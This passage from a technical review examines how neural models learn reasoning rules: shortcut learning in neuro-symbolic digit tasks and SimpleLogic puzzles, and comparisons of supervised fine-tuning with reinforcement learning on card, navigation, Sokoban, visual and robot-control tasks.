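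Marconato and colleagues confirmed this with three neuro-symbolic methods. They gave the network the true bits as input, which made perception trivial. For each method, they collected 30 training runs that fitted the answers almost perfectly, and all of these runs had learned a shortcut.

Forcing the network to handle each digit separately eliminated the shortcuts. Suppose the same small network reads each of the three digits on its own. It can read them correctly, swap 0 and 1, or report the same value for both. Swapping reverses the XOR of three digits, and a constant reading always gives the same answer, so only the correct reading fits the data.

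Handling digits separately does not always ensure that a model recognizes them correctly. In an addition task where training covered only 16 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, one method reached an F1 score of 99.3% on the sums but 0.2% on the digits. In another experiment, networks trained on addition alone scored about 0% on the digits, while those trained on sums and products at once scored at least 98%.

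Concept labels are the most direct remedy. If they cover every concept in every possible combination, only the correct reading of the images fits. Labels are expensive, but a few may help a lot. *Soft Symbol Grounding for Prototypical Concepts* (2026) gives the example of two digits that sum to 10. Nine pairs fit, from 1 and 9 to 9 and 1, but one labelled image of each digit is enough to resolve the ambiguity. In *Weakly supervised concept Bottleneck Learning for Robust Two stage Object centric visual* (2026), a two-stage system for rendered scenes of simple objects needed labels for as little as 1% to 15% of the concepts to compete with end-to-end methods.

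Labels helped less on real driving images. Marconato and colleagues added concept labels to a system with built-in traffic rules. Its concept F1 score rose from 39.4% to 60.5%, but its score on the driving decisions fell from 71.4% to 68.2%, so a comparison based only on decisions would have favored the version with the worse concepts.

### Learning the rule as a program

Some newer systems still execute the rule exactly but learn it from examples. In *Synthesizing Visual Concepts as Vision-Language Programs*, Wüst, Stammer and colleagues (2025) gave a VLM a small set of images, some that satisfied a hidden rule and some that didn't. The VLM proposed relevant objects, properties and actions, then described each image in those terms. A search procedure combined these terms into short logical programs and kept the one that classified the most examples correctly, breaking ties by choosing the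 program that was most probable under a simple grammar.

On CLEVR-Hans3, a set of rendered scenes with fairly complex rules, this raised the accuracy of Qwen2.5-VL-7B from 46.1% to 86.1%. On photographs, the model's accuracy rose from 73.2% to 80.5% on one dataset but fell from 66.2% to 62.9% on another, where the researchers found many labelling errors. They also had a language model propose the rule from the same structured descriptions. The search did better than the language model, so most of the gain came from the reasoning step.

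A program found this way applies its rule exactly, but the rule may be wrong. For the concept "carrying a surfboard", the search with 20 examples found a program that checked only whether someone was holding something. This program was right on 96% of the examples, but it relied on a statistical feature, as an end-to-end model might. With 100 examples, the search found a program that also required walking and a surfboard.

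A person can read the program and correct it. On CLEVR-Hans3, Wüst and colleagues noticed that some programs used the colours red and gold, which coincided with the right answer in the examples. Removing those two colours from the vocabulary improved accuracy by 13.3%.

### Where each approach generalises

Dividing the task makes a system more robust to some changes and less robust to others. *Generalization Differences between End-to-End and Neuro-Symbolic Vision-Language Reasoning Systems* (Zhu, Thomason and Jia, 2022) compared the two approaches on questions about photographs. In the neuro-symbolic system, a language model turned each question into a program, and a separate vision model listed the objects and relations in the image.

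One test used yes-or-no questions about several images. The researchers placed each image among unrelated ones, asked the question again for each set, and counted the combined answer as yes if any separate answer was yes. A model that applies the question's logic should give the same result as it did for the original question. The accuracy of VisualBERT, an end-to-end model, fell from 72.1% to 52.5%, and 93% of its answers were no. In its training data, questions with irrelevant images had usually had the answer "no". The neuro-symbolic system's accuracy went from 70.9% to 70.8%.

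The order reversed when Zhu and colleagues trained systems on one question dataset, GQA, and tested them on another, VQA. On open-ended questions, the end-to-end model LXMERT scored 78.7% and the neuro-symbolic system scored 8.3%. About 80% of the neuro-symbolic system's programs referred to an object that was missing from the vision model's list, sometimes only because the program and the list had different words for it, such as "mattress" and "bed". End-to-end models don't match words to an object list, so they can't make this error.

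Kamali and Kordjamshidi (2025), in *NePTune*, tried to make the connection between the two parts less brittle. Their programs query a VLM with yes-or-no questions about each object and keep the probability of "yes" instead of a firm decision. To check whether an object is both brown and a dog, the program takes the lower of the two probabilities. NePTune scored 92.65% on CLEVR, a benchmark of questions about rendered scenes, without task-specific training. ViperGPT scored 36.05%, and the underlying VLM scored 90.25% on its own. Most of the improvement over the VLM came from counting, where accuracy rose from 74.60% to 87.10%. On questions that compare the attributes of two objects, accuracy fell from 98.61% to 91.94%. The VLM was already good at these comparisons, and judgements such as "same colour" were among the hardest to obtain from it through separate yes-or-no questions.

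## Text logic puzzles: failure even when training covers every case

A model fine-tuned only on rows of three digits could fail on rows of five simply because it has never seen one. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2022) largely avoid this problem in *On the Paradox of Learning to Reason from Data*. They fine-tuned a language model on logic puzzles written in English, then tested it on puzzles generated by a different program. The training program could have produced any of the test puzzles. There is also no image to misread, and the model only has to choose between True and False.

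### The puzzles

Zhang and colleagues named their puzzle space SimpleLogic. Each puzzle has facts, if-then rules and a query, as in this small example:

- Facts: Alice is happy. Alice is tall.
- Rules: If happy, then kind. If kind and tall, then brave. If brave and rude, then proud.
- Query: Is Alice brave?

The answer is True, because happy implies kind, and kind and tall together imply brave. If the query were "proud", the answer would be False, because nothing shows that Alice is rude, and in SimpleLogic a statement is False unless it can be proved. A simple procedure called forward chaining solves every such puzzle. It applies each rule whose conditions hold, adds the conclusions to the facts, and repeats until it proves the query or finds nothing new.

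A puzzle contains 5 to 30 predicates (properties such as "happy") from a list of 150 adjectives, whose ordinary meanings are irrelevant. It has at most four times as many rules as predicates, and each rule has one to three conditions. The depth ranges from 0 to 6. For a True query, the depth is that of the shallowest proof, so it is 2 for "brave" and 0 for a query that is already a fact. For a False query, it is how far back a search from the query must go before every possible proof has failed.

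The if-then rules are part of the input and differ from puzzle to puzzle. The procedure for deciding whether the query follows from them, forward chaining, is always the same, so it is the fixed rule here, as XOR was for the digits.

### A network that solves every puzzle

Zhang and colleagues fine-tuned BERT, a small language model by current standards. Before training it, they chose weights by hand that make each layer after the first perform one round of forward chaining, which proved that the architecture can solve the puzzles.

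The first layer packs each rule into a vector with slots for three conditions and a conclusion. Each slot holds a code for the predicate's name and a truth value. A fact becomes a rule whose conditions are always true, and dummy conditions fill any empty slots. Every later layer then does two things:

1. Attention looks for each condition among the conclusions of all the rules and copies its truth value. The copied value is between 0.8 and 1 if some rule has already established the condition, and between 0 and 0.2 otherwise.
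2. The layer's feed-forward part adds the three values to get s, and sets the truth value of the conclusion to 10 · [ReLU(s − 2.3) − ReLU(s − 2.4)], where ReLU(z) is z if z is positive and 0 otherwise.

If all three conditions hold, s is at least 2.4 and the formula gives 1. If even one fails, s is at most 2.2 and the formula gives 0.

A model with n layers can solve every puzzle of depth up to n − 2 in this way. The standard version of BERT has 12 layers, and the hand-built network scored 100% on puzzles of depth up to 10. If a trained BERT fails at depth 6, it isn't because the model lacks capacity. The hand-built network doesn't show whether training would find such weights, and neither did the transformer that researchers designed by hand to compute parity.

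### Two ways to draw puzzles

Large puzzles vastly outnumber small ones, so over 99.99% of puzzles drawn uniformly from SimpleLogic would have 30 predicates and 120 rules. Zhang and colleagues therefore used two other sampling methods that produce a mix of sizes.

Rule-priority (RP) sampling picks the numbers of predicates, facts and rules, then fills in the facts and rules at random. It then chooses a random query and finds its answer by forward chaining.

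Label-priority (LP) sampling starts from the answers. It arranges the predicates in layers and labels each predicate True or False at random. Each predicate beyond the first layer gets a rule whose conditions come from the layer before and share its label. The True predicates in the first layer become the facts. It then adds random rules to hide the layers, leaving out any that would contradict the labels.

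According to Zhang and colleagues, both methods can produce every puzzle in SimpleLogic. This is clear for RP, which draws facts and rules freely, but does not seem to hold for LP as their appendix describes it. The puzzle about Alice is a counterexample. "Brave" follows only from "kind" and "tall", which LP would have to draw from the same layer, but it can't because "kind" is derived and "tall" is a fact. Training on RP and testing on LP is therefore the cleaner experiment.

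RP can produce every puzzle, but the model trained on only a sample of them. Zhang and colleagues drew 80,000 puzzles for each depth, or 560,000 for each method, before setting some aside for validation and testing. Puzzles with the layered structure of LP might be very rare in the RP sample. The objection about unseen inputs therefore still applies here, though much less than it does for five-digit pictures.

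### The same procedure, a different sample

The table gives the percentage of correct answers at each depth. Each column heading names the training puzzles first and the test puzzles second. LP\* is a variant of LP with more alternative proofs.

| Depth | RP → RP | RP → LP | LP → LP | LP → RP | Both → both | Both → LP\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 97.3 | 99.9 | 98.1 |
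| 1 | 99.8 | 99.8 | 100.0 | 66.9 | 99.9 | 97.2 |
| 2 | 99.7 | 99.3 | 99.9 | 53.0 | 99.8 | 92.5 |
| 3 | 99.3 | 96.0 | 99.9 | 54.2 | 99.4 | 80.3 |
| 4 | 98.3 | 90.4 | 99.7 | 59.5 | 98.8 | 65.8 |
| 5 | 97.5 | 75.0 | 99.7 | 65.6 | 98.1 | 55.6 |
| 6 | 95.5 | 57.3 | 99.0 | 69.2 | 95.6 | 55.2 |

At depth 6, BERT trained on RP gets 95.5% of new RP puzzles right but only 57.3% of LP puzzles. Both sets cover the same range of sizes and depths, so longer inputs or proofs can't explain the gap.

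A model trained on both RP and LP puzzles does well on new puzzles of both kinds, but its accuracy still drops to 55.2% on the deepest LP\* puzzles. If it had been tested only on RP and LP, it would have seemed to have learned the procedure.

Zhang and colleagues conclude that BERT has not learned to reason, which is hard to dispute for deep puzzles. But the RP model stays above 99% on LP puzzles of depth 2 or less, so it may have learned a form of forward chaining that works on both kinds of puzzle when few steps are needed. The LP model seems to have learned less, since it scores 66.9% on RP puzzles that need a single step.

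The LP model's accuracy on RP falls to 53.0% at depth 2, then climbs to 69.2% at depth 6. If its errors built up with each step, accuracy would keep falling. The rise suggests that the model is responding to some other feature of the puzzles, one that happens to match the answer more often in deeper puzzles.

### How the number of rules gives away the answer

Adding a rule to a puzzle can make an unprovable query provable but never the reverse, so puzzles with more rules are more likely to have the answer True. Among the RP puzzles, the answer is True for 49.9% of those with 38 rules and 92.7% of those with 80 rules. A model could be right on more than 90% of the 80-rule puzzles by always answering True, without looking at the query.

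The number of rules is thus a statistical feature, much like the variety of objects in the KandLogic pictures. What makes it unreliable is that its link to the answer depends on the sampling. Write t(x) = 1 if the answer to puzzle x is True and 0 if it is False. Then

p(True | r rules) = sum over all puzzles x with r rules of p(x | r rules) · t(x).

Logic fixes each puzzle's answer, t(x), but the sampling method determines p(x | r rules), the distribution of puzzles with r rules. Changing the sampling method can therefore change how a feature such as the number of rules relates to the answer, even though each puzzle's answer stays the same.

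In *The Scaling Properties of Implicit Deductive Reasoning in Transformers*, Vompa and Tammet (2026) measured several of these relations in their own versions of the RP and LP data. The table gives each feature's correlation with a True answer.

| Feature | RP | LP |
|---|---|---|
| Number of rules | 0.28 | 0.42 |
| Number of facts | 0.12 | −0.17 |
| Number of times the query's predicate appears | 0.43 | −0.07 |
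| Ratio of rules to facts | −0.14 | 0.44 |

If a model learned from RP to answer True when the query's predicate appears often, doing so would not help it on LP. If a model learned from LP to rely on the ratio of rules to facts, it would do slightly worse on RP than if it had ignored the ratio.

Vompa and Tammet also found that the usual way of balancing the data by depth leaves a clue to the answer. Forward chaining can run for at least six rounds in a True puzzle of depth 6, but it usually runs out of new conclusions much sooner in a False RP puzzle whose backward search has the same depth. How far the deductions spread therefore helps predict the answer, and it becomes a stronger predictor as depth increases. This may partly explain why the LP model did better on the deepest RP puzzles, but nobody has tested this.

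### Removing one clue, then several

To test whether BERT used the number of rules, Zhang and colleagues built a new training set in which this number no longer predicted the answer. For each number of rules up to 80, they discarded puzzles until half of those left were True. They kept the mix of sizes and the total number of puzzles the same as before. To have enough left, they had to generate about 5.6 million puzzles, ten times the original amount.

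BERT trained on the balanced set scored 68.1% on LP at depth 6, up from 57.3%. It also did slightly better on ordinary RP puzzles of that depth, scoring 97.0% compared with 95.5% for the model trained on ordinary RP data. The latter model's score fell to 88.3% on the balanced puzzles.

Zhang and colleagues argue that only reliance on the number of rules can explain this last drop. That seems a little too strong, because the balanced puzzles may also be harder. Even the model trained on balanced puzzles scores 2.6 points lower on them than on ordinary RP puzzles, while the other model scores 7.2 points lower. The difference, between 4 and 5 points, is a fairer estimate of the effect of relying on the number of rules.

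The gain on LP covers only about a quarter of the gap between 57.3% and 100%. Other statistical features may explain the rest, and there are many candidates. One is the average number of predicates per rule, counting a fact as a rule with one predicate. Rules with more conditions are harder to satisfy, so a high average makes a True answer less likely.

Balancing several features together quickly becomes expensive. Suppose a share p of the puzzles with some combination of features is True, with p above one half. To keep the same number of these puzzles while making half of them False, one has to generate k times as many, where

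k · (1 − p) = ½, so k = 1 / (2(1 − p)).

The more precisely the features identify the answer, the closer p is to 1 and the larger k becomes. Zhang and colleagues give this example for RP:

| Puzzles with | Share True | Times the data needed |
|---|---|---|
| 15 facts | 90.8% | 5.5 |
| 15 facts and an average of 2.65 to 2.75 predicates per rule | 97.5% | 20.0 |
| The same, and 58 rules | 99.1% | 55.6 |

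These figures are lower bounds, because other combinations can be even more lopsided. Zhang and colleagues infer that removing all such features from the data is not feasible.

To balance the puzzles without discarding any, Vompa and Tammet edited each one to make a partner with the opposite answer and nearly the same counts. For example, they might delete a rule that the proof needs and add a useless rule with the same conclusion. This only doubles the data, and it cut the correlation between the number of rules and the answer in RP from 0.277 to 0.019. The edits do not balance every combination of features, and a model might still learn to tell the edited puzzles from the originals.

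Vompa and Tammet trained four versions of a small transformer only on final answers, with and without the edited puzzles. All four scored between 87% and 92% on RP without the edited puzzles, but three fell to between 53% and 56% with them. Those three learned almost nothing once the easy clues were gone, which is stronger evidence for Zhang and colleagues' explanation than their own balancing experiment. The fourth still reached 83.3%, so models trained on answers alone do not always depend on the clues that the edits removed.

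### Larger models and written steps

BERT is small and has to answer without writing out intermediate steps. Vompa and Tammet tested how much each of these limits matters, starting with open models of about 30 billion parameters. They gave these models a short example of the format instead of fine-tuning them. Accuracy on LP was about 50% from depth 2 onwards when the models had to answer directly. With a chain of thought, Qwen 3 stayed above 90% on both RP and LP.

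Model size alone therefore doesn't remove the difficulty, at least without fine-tuning, while written steps can. This is the same pattern as with parity.

They also trained small transformers from scratch on RP puzzles of depth up to 6. Some learned to give only the answer, and others learned to write out the forward chaining. A third group learned to do both, but each answer came from a separate branch that could not see the written steps. This third group was a way to test whether learning to write the steps improves direct answers.

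The table gives the percentage of correct answers. Like BERT, all of these models process the whole puzzle in both directions. They have eight layers unless the table gives another number.

| Training | How the model answers | RP | LP | LP, depth 7–12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | Directly | 89.2 | 56.8 | 49.3 |
| Steps only | With steps | 99.5 | 93.0 | 76.6 |
| Answers and steps | Directly | 98.4 | 81.0 | 55.4 |
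| Answers and steps, plus edited puzzles | Directly | 98.4 | 85.7 | 62.7 |
| The same, 128 layers | Directly | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.2 |
| The same, 128 layers | With steps | 100.0 | 99.9 | 98.3 |

Trained on answers alone, the model performs much like BERT, with high accuracy on RP but little better than guessing on LP. Adding the steps to the training data raises the accuracy of its direct answers on LP by 24 points, even though it writes no steps during testing. With enough layers, it is as accurate on LP as on RP for puzzles of the depths used in training.

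When Vompa and Tammet trained models of 8, 16 and 32 layers without supervising the reasoning steps, the deeper models did no better than the shallowest. So Zhang and colleagues' pessimism about learning to reason from data looks right for data that contain only answers, but too broad for data that also include the steps.

Learning the procedure takes many more layers than representing it. BERT's 12 layers are enough in principle to solve puzzles of depth 10. But on LP puzzles of depth 6 or less, the trained models needed 48 layers before their accuracy when answering directly stayed within one percentage point of their accuracy when writing out the steps.

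Scores can also vary much more between training runs on unfamiliar puzzles than on familiar ones. When Vompa and Tammet repeated the training on answers and steps three times without the edited puzzles, scores averaged 97.5% on RP (standard deviation 1.5 points) and 76.9% on LP (standard deviation 5.8 points). This variation is a reason to want more than one run per task in the picture experiments as well.

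These small models also received extra help that a pretrained model does not get: input labels that marked which symbols were facts, conditions and conclusions. The closest text counterpart to the experiments with digits and shapes would be to fine-tune a large pretrained model on answers alone and then change the sampling method, which Vompa and Tammet did not do.

### The same puzzles with new names

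Models trained to write out their reasoning steps can still fail when a puzzle changes. In *To See the Unseen*, Lazić, Fowl and colleagues (2026) trained transformers to write out forward chaining on puzzles similar to RP, then replaced some or all of the predicates with symbols that had never appeared in training. The logic of the puzzles stayed the same, but the standard models failed even when only the query was renamed. They had learned never to write the unfamiliar symbols, so they skipped them or replaced them with familiar predicates.

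When all the predicates were new, the models also had trouble telling them apart. A language model keeps a vector of weights for each symbol it can output. Lazić and colleagues proved that, for two symbols that never occur as outputs in training, each step of ordinary gradient descent multiplies the distance between their vectors by at most

1 − ηλ + ηr²p.

Here η is the learning rate, λ is the strength of weight decay (a penalty that shrinks the weights), r bounds the size of the model's internal features, and p is the highest probability the model gives to either symbol. As the model learns that these symbols never occur, p approaches 0 and the factor drops below 1. The two vectors then move closer together until the model can hardly distinguish them.

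The remedies address this problem without changing the reasoning. When the researchers froze the symbol vectors at their random starting values, all the models could handle new names. Regularly resetting the vectors during training also worked if the training data used enough different names or the model had an added mechanism for copying symbols from the puzzle. The models had evidently learned a procedure that did not depend on particular names, but they couldn't apply it to symbols they could not write or tell apart. They could therefore fail a reasoning test even when their reasoning was sound, as a VLM can when it misreads digits.

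### Longer proofs

*Can Large Language Models Learn Formal Logic?* (2025) describes Llama models fine-tuned to write complete formal proofs of depths 7, 10 and 13. The 8-billion-parameter model generalised to deeper proofs, and the 1-billion-parameter model did so less well. Model size may therefore matter more when the training data contain the steps than when they contain only answers.

Depth can be a misleading measure of difficulty. In many datasets, the generator plants a proof of a chosen length, but *Certify What You Plant* (2026) points out that a five-step proof shows only that five steps are enough, and a shorter proof may exist. SimpleLogic avoids this problem for True queries because it counts the shallowest proof. *Certify What You Plant* also found that deep proofs came with a clue to the answer. After balancing this clue, the paper found that examples that truly need their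 full number of steps trained models about as well as examples that do not.

Reinforcement learning has given mixed results on such problems. Vompa and Tammet applied GRPO, a common method, to their best models that write out their steps and saw no meaningful improvement on unfamiliar puzzles. A second method, FlowRL, made the models miss more deductions as the depth increased.

By contrast, the transformer in *Outcome-Based RL Provably Leads Transformers to Reason* (2026) was trained on problems that needed at most four steps and also solved problems that needed up to eleven. Its task, following a single chain, is simpler than choosing among dozens of rules. Vompa and Tammet's models also started with less left to gain, because they had already learned to write correct steps from examples.

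## A card game and street navigation: does the training method matter?

The picture models that failed on longer rows of digits had all learned by supervised fine-tuning (SFT), which trains a model to imitate example outputs. Reinforcement learning (RL) instead rewards the model for good outputs it produces itself. *SFT Memorizes, RL Generalizes* (Chu, Zhai and colleagues, 2025) compared the two methods on a card game and a street-navigation task. Its title has become a common shorthand for the difference between them.

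They used Llama-3.2-Vision-11B for both tasks. They first trained it with SFT so that it wrote answers in the required format. From that checkpoint they continued with either more SFT or RL, using the same amount of computation for each.

### Two tasks and two kinds of change

In the card game, GeneralPoints, the model sees four playing cards and must write a formula that uses each card's number once and equals 24. It first lists the cards and their numbers, then gives the formula. The SFT examples therefore include a correct reading of the picture, unlike the end-to-end training on digits.

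The navigation task uses V-IRL, a simulator built from real street views. The model gets written directions, such as an instruction to keep walking until a certain hotel is behind it on the right. At each point it sees the views to the front, right, back and left, and chooses to move forward, turn or stop. It completes a route only if every action is correct. Both tasks also have a version in which text replaces the pictures.

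For each task, Chu and colleagues changed the pictures in one test and the rule in another. In the picture tests, they trained models on black cards and tested them on red ones for the card game, and trained models on New York routes and tested them in nine cities around the world for navigation. The rule stayed fixed in these tests, so they are covariate shifts like the red digits.

In the rule tests, a jack, queen or king counts as 10 during training but as 11, 12 or 13 in the test. With an ace, a 3, a 6 and a king, the training rule allows 3 × 10 − 6 × 1 = 24, while the test rule requires a solution such as (13 − 1) × 6 ÷ 3 = 24. In navigation, the model learns to turn towards compass points such as northeast and must then use "left", "right", "slightly left" and "slightly right" in the test. The prompt states the new rule each time, so a model can succeed by following it, but one that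 has learned only the training rule will fail.

### Repeated attempts with a verifier

During RL, a program called a verifier checks each answer and returns a reward with a short message, for example that the formula is incorrect. The answer and the message go into the prompt, and the model tries again. It gets up to five attempts in the card game and two in navigation. PPO, a common RL algorithm, then adjusts the weights to make outputs with higher rewards more likely.

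A formula that equals 24 earns 5 points. A legal formula with the wrong total loses 1, one that uses numbers not on the cards loses 2, and most other illegal outputs lose 3. In the picture version, misreading the cards loses a further 1.5. Navigation is scored similarly, with 1 point for a correct action and a penalty for missing a landmark.

The verifier also checks attempts during testing, and a hand of cards counts as solved if any attempt succeeds. This favors the RL model, which learned to use the verifier's messages, over the SFT model, which learned from single correct answers. To test whether this explained the difference between the models, Chu and colleagues fine-tuned a model on text versions of the card game that included failed attempts and verifier messages, but its accuracy under the new rule still fell.

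The repeated attempts did help RL, though. On the text card game, RL improved accuracy under the new rule by 5.99 percentage points with ten attempts, but by only 0.48 points with one.

### Red cards and unfamiliar cities

The table gives the percentage of hands solved and routes completed in the picture tests.

| Test | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red cards | 23.6 | 41.2 | 13.7 |
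| New cities | 16.7 | 77.8 | 11.1 |

The navigation test has only 18 routes, so these percentages correspond to 3 completed routes at the start, 14 after RL and 2 after more SFT. The gain of 11 routes after RL is far too large to be chance, but the loss of one route after more SFT is no evidence that SFT did harm.

The strict scoring also widens the gap. If a route has ten steps and errors are independent, a model that completes 16.7% of routes gets about 84% of its actions right, and one that completes 77.8% gets about 97.5% right. RL has made the model much more reliable, but the improvement per action is smaller than the improvement per route.

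The card result need not conflict with the finding that red digits barely affected the model that Chen and colleagues fine-tuned. Chen and colleagues tested one trained model on the original digits and on red ones. The table above compares accuracy on the same red cards at different stages of training, so it does not show how much the change of colour reduces accuracy.

In the picture version of the game, SFT did poorly even in-distribution, so the model may have been nearly as bad on the cards it was trained on as on the red ones. Chu and colleagues made ten more attempts with different learning rates and with parts of the model frozen, but none showed a rising trend beyond 30%, and they list this as an unresolved problem. The 13.7% on red cards is weak evidence that SFT fails to carry a rule over to new pictures, because the model had hardly learned to apply the rule to the old ones.

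### Better card reading

Chu and colleagues also measured how often the model recognised all four cards. Both this rate and the share of hands it solved rose with more RL and fell with more SFT, so part of RL's advantage comes from recognising the cards better.

They suspect that SFT neglects recognition because the cards take up far fewer tokens in each example than the rest of the answer. SFT does not always damage perception, though, since it improved reading in the digit experiments.

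The paper credits RL's better card recognition to a reward based on outcomes, but the reward included a separate penalty for misread cards. Training without that penalty would show whether rewarding correct formulas is enough to improve recognition.

### When the rule changes

The next table shows accuracy under the new rules. Card accuracy is the percentage of hands solved. Navigation accuracy is the percentage of single actions that are correct, so it is not comparable with the figures for completed routes above.

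| Task | Starting checkpoint | After RL | After more SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cards, text | 11.5 | 15.0 | 3.4 |
| Cards, pictures | 11.2 | 14.2 | 5.6 |
| Navigation, text | 80.8 | 91.8 | 1.3 |
| Navigation, pictures | 35.7 | 45.0 | 2.5 |

RL helps and SFT hurts in every row, including those without pictures, so perception can't explain the whole pattern. But "generalizes" overstates some of these results. After RL, the model still fails on about six out of seven picture hands under the new rule. In navigation with pictures, it completes no more than 1% of whole routes after either method.

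SFT's navigation scores are strangely low. The commands for moving forward and stopping are the same under both rules, so a model whose only mistake was to keep using compass points should still get those steps right. Accuracy of 1.3% or 2.5% suggests that more SFT damaged something besides the model's choice of words for turns.

The card test also changes both the rule and the numbers. Every test hand contains a face card, so the model must calculate with numbers above 10, which never occurred in training. It might fail because it ignores the new rule, or because it follows the rule but can't do the arithmetic.

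The results of RL depend heavily on the model it starts from. When Chu and colleagues applied RL to the text card game without any SFT, the model wrote long, unstructured responses from which the verifier could not extract an answer, and no run improved. RL also failed to correct a navigation model that had received too much SFT and got fewer than 1% of actions right under the new rule. The model kept using the old rule. This is to be expected, because RL can only reinforce outputs the model sometimes produces. The experiment therefore compares SFT followed by RL with SFT followed by more SFT, and the initial SFT has to stop at a suitable point.

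### Prompts that never change

Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025) argue in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization* that much of SFT's apparent failure comes from the training data. They used text versions of the card game and of Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto targets. The Sokoban moves were always called up, down, left and right in training, but the test prompts renamed them, for example as A, B, C and D.

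Models fine-tuned on answers alone scored 0% with the new names. To find out why, Lin and colleagues built a test in which the prompt gave the new names but the scoring program accepted only the old ones. Qwen2.5-7B scored 93% on it, close to its 98% on the original task. It could still solve the puzzles, but it had learned to ignore a part of the prompt that was the same in every training example. The XOR prompts also never vary, so a model trained on them could learn to ignore them too.

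To remedy this, the researchers varied the prompts. Each Sokoban training example named the moves with four random words, which the prompt explained. In the card game, the value of the face cards varied from example to example. They also tried training examples with written steps (a chain of thought) before the answer.

The table gives success rates in per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. "Larger Sokoban" has a 10 × 10 grid and two boxes, while training used a 6 × 6 grid and one box.

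| Training | Sokoban | Moves renamed A–D | Larger Sokoban | Cards | J, Q, K = 7 | J, Q, K = 11, 12, 13 | Five cards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers only | 98 | 0 | 19 | 61 | 25 | 6 | 0 |
| Answers, varied prompts | 91 | 92 | 9 | 78 | 70 | 7 | 1 |
| Chain of thought | 100 | 73 | 28 | 95 | 90 | 86 | 26 |
| Chain of thought, varied prompts | 100 | 97 | 40 | 96 | 93 | 89 | 29 |
| RL | 90 | 76 | 10 | 93 | 87 | 80 | 22 |

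Varied prompts solve the renaming problem without any RL. They also work when face cards count as 7, a number the model can already use. But in the original test, where face cards count as 11, 12 and 13, varied prompts raise accuracy only from 6% to 7%. The model needs a chain of thought to handle these larger numbers. For the card game, then, Lin and colleagues go too far when they conclude that prompt variety resolves the failures that Chu and colleagues reported.

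The columns for larger Sokoban and five cards are closest to the tests with more digits, since the rule stays the same and the number of objects grows. Varied prompts alone don't help in either test. In Sokoban, RL reaches 10%, compared with 19% for training on answers alone. With five cards, RL reaches 22% and the best supervised model 29%, but on a second backbone, Llama-3.1-8B, RL leads by 37% to 23%. Written steps help in both Sokoban and the card game, as they did with parity and the logic puzzles, but every method loses most of its accuracy when the hand grows by one card.

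These results don't show that SFT can replace RL. The researchers took the chains of thought from a Qwen3-8B model they had first trained with RL on the same tasks, and kept only its correct solutions. SFT may therefore have just passed on a procedure that RL had produced. The RL baseline was also weak in places. For example, Llama reached only 43% on the original Sokoban task. For every method, the researchers reported the checkpoint with the best average over the tests, including the changed ones. A developer without such tests couldn't choose a checkpoint this way.

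### How long to train

In Lin and colleagues' experiments, accuracy under changed instructions usually rose briefly during answer-only training and then collapsed, so stopping early would have helped. Ren, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT*, fine-tuned language models on mathematics examples with long chains of thought and tested them on science questions and programming as well. By contrast, accuracy on these other subjects often fell at first, then recovered and rose above its starting level.

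Repeating a small set of examples improved accuracy more than training once on a larger set. Qwen3-14B scored 44.1% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, before fine-tuning. One pass through 20,000 examples raised its score to 46.8%, while eight passes through 2,500 examples, the same total number processed, raised it to 59.9%. However, training for 16 passes at a high constant learning rate eventually lowered accuracy, even on mathematics.

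The training examples did not need to cover the subject of the test. Training on long solutions to a simple arithmetic game raised the same model's score on the science questions to 53.0%, compared with 48.3% after training on mathematics examples with the chains of thought removed. Ren and colleagues think the model picks up general habits such as checking a result and going back after a mistake. Smaller models gained little or got worse, though they tended to copy the length of the solutions.

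This weakens any general claim that SFT memorises. It is less directly relevant to XOR, where each training answer is a single digit and contains no procedure to copy.

### RL on other visual tasks

Several groups have compared SFT and RL on models that take images. In *Boosting the Generalization and Reasoning of Vision Language Models*, Deng, Zou and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-VL-3B to locate objects in one collection of images and tested it on another. The table shows its accuracy.

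| Training | Original collection | New collection |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 75.2 | 52.3 |
| RL | 88.3 | 64.2 |

RL scores higher than SFT on both collections, but accuracy still drops between them by 23 points with SFT and 24 with RL. On this task, RL made the model more accurate but no more robust. SFT also improved accuracy on the new collection, where the model had scored only 22.3% before any fine-tuning. Adding a curriculum that moves from yes-or-no questions to multiple choice and then open answers raised RL's score on the new collection to 67.1%.

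RL's lead was much larger when Deng and colleagues trained on geometry and other visual mathematics and tested on counting objects in rendered scenes. RL scored 74.1% and SFT 30.8%, but this test changed the task as well as the pictures. They also list the original model's score as 40.8% in one place and 17.8% in another, so it is unclear whether SFT helped or hurt. The learning rate for RL was twenty times the one for SFT, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to the training method.

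Li and colleagues taught Qwen2.5-VL models two visual skills separately, adding up the areas of labelled shapes and finding the shape nearest to a target on a grid. They then asked the models for the combined area of the target and its nearest neighbour. The 7-billion-parameter model scored 13.0% before training, 31.2% after RL and 7.2% after SFT, even though the SFT examples included the reasoning.

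When text replaced the pictures in both training and test, RL reached 81.2% on the combined question. With pictures, the same kind of training gave 74.6% on areas and 83.2% on positions. If a correct combined answer required getting one area and one position right, and errors were independent, the model would have scored about 62%, twice its actual score. So errors on the single skills do not explain the whole gap.

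The score rose to 52.8% when the model first had to describe the picture in words and received rewards for correct intermediate results as well as for the final answer. The description alone didn't help (28.0%), and the intermediate rewards alone gave 39.6%. This again favours supervising the steps over rewarding only the answer.

Li and colleagues also changed the questions for the single skills. When the question asked for the largest area instead of the total, the 7-billion-parameter model scored 95.0% after RL and 1.4% after SFT. The SFT result resembles that of a model that ignores a changed prompt. But when the question asked for the farthest shape instead of the nearest, the 3-billion-parameter model did better after SFT (74.2%) than after RL (44.0%).

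Robot control experiments most clearly separate changes in pictures from other changes. In *What Can RL Bring to VLA Generalization?*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned OpenVLA, a model that turns camera images and instructions into robot movements. In a simulator, the model had to pick up an object and put it in a container. The SFT model learned from 16,000 demonstrations, and adding more did not improve its performance. SFT and RL performed about equally well under training conditions.

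With new table surfaces, textures and image noise, RL only matched SFT. It did better with unfamiliar objects, and much better when the robot or the objects started in new positions or an object moved during the task. Liu and colleagues suggest that trial and error took the RL model through a wider range of positions and let it practise recovering from failed grasps, something the demonstrations never showed. Both methods used the same 16 tables in training, and neither seems to have made the model robust to visual changes beyond the variety in those tables.

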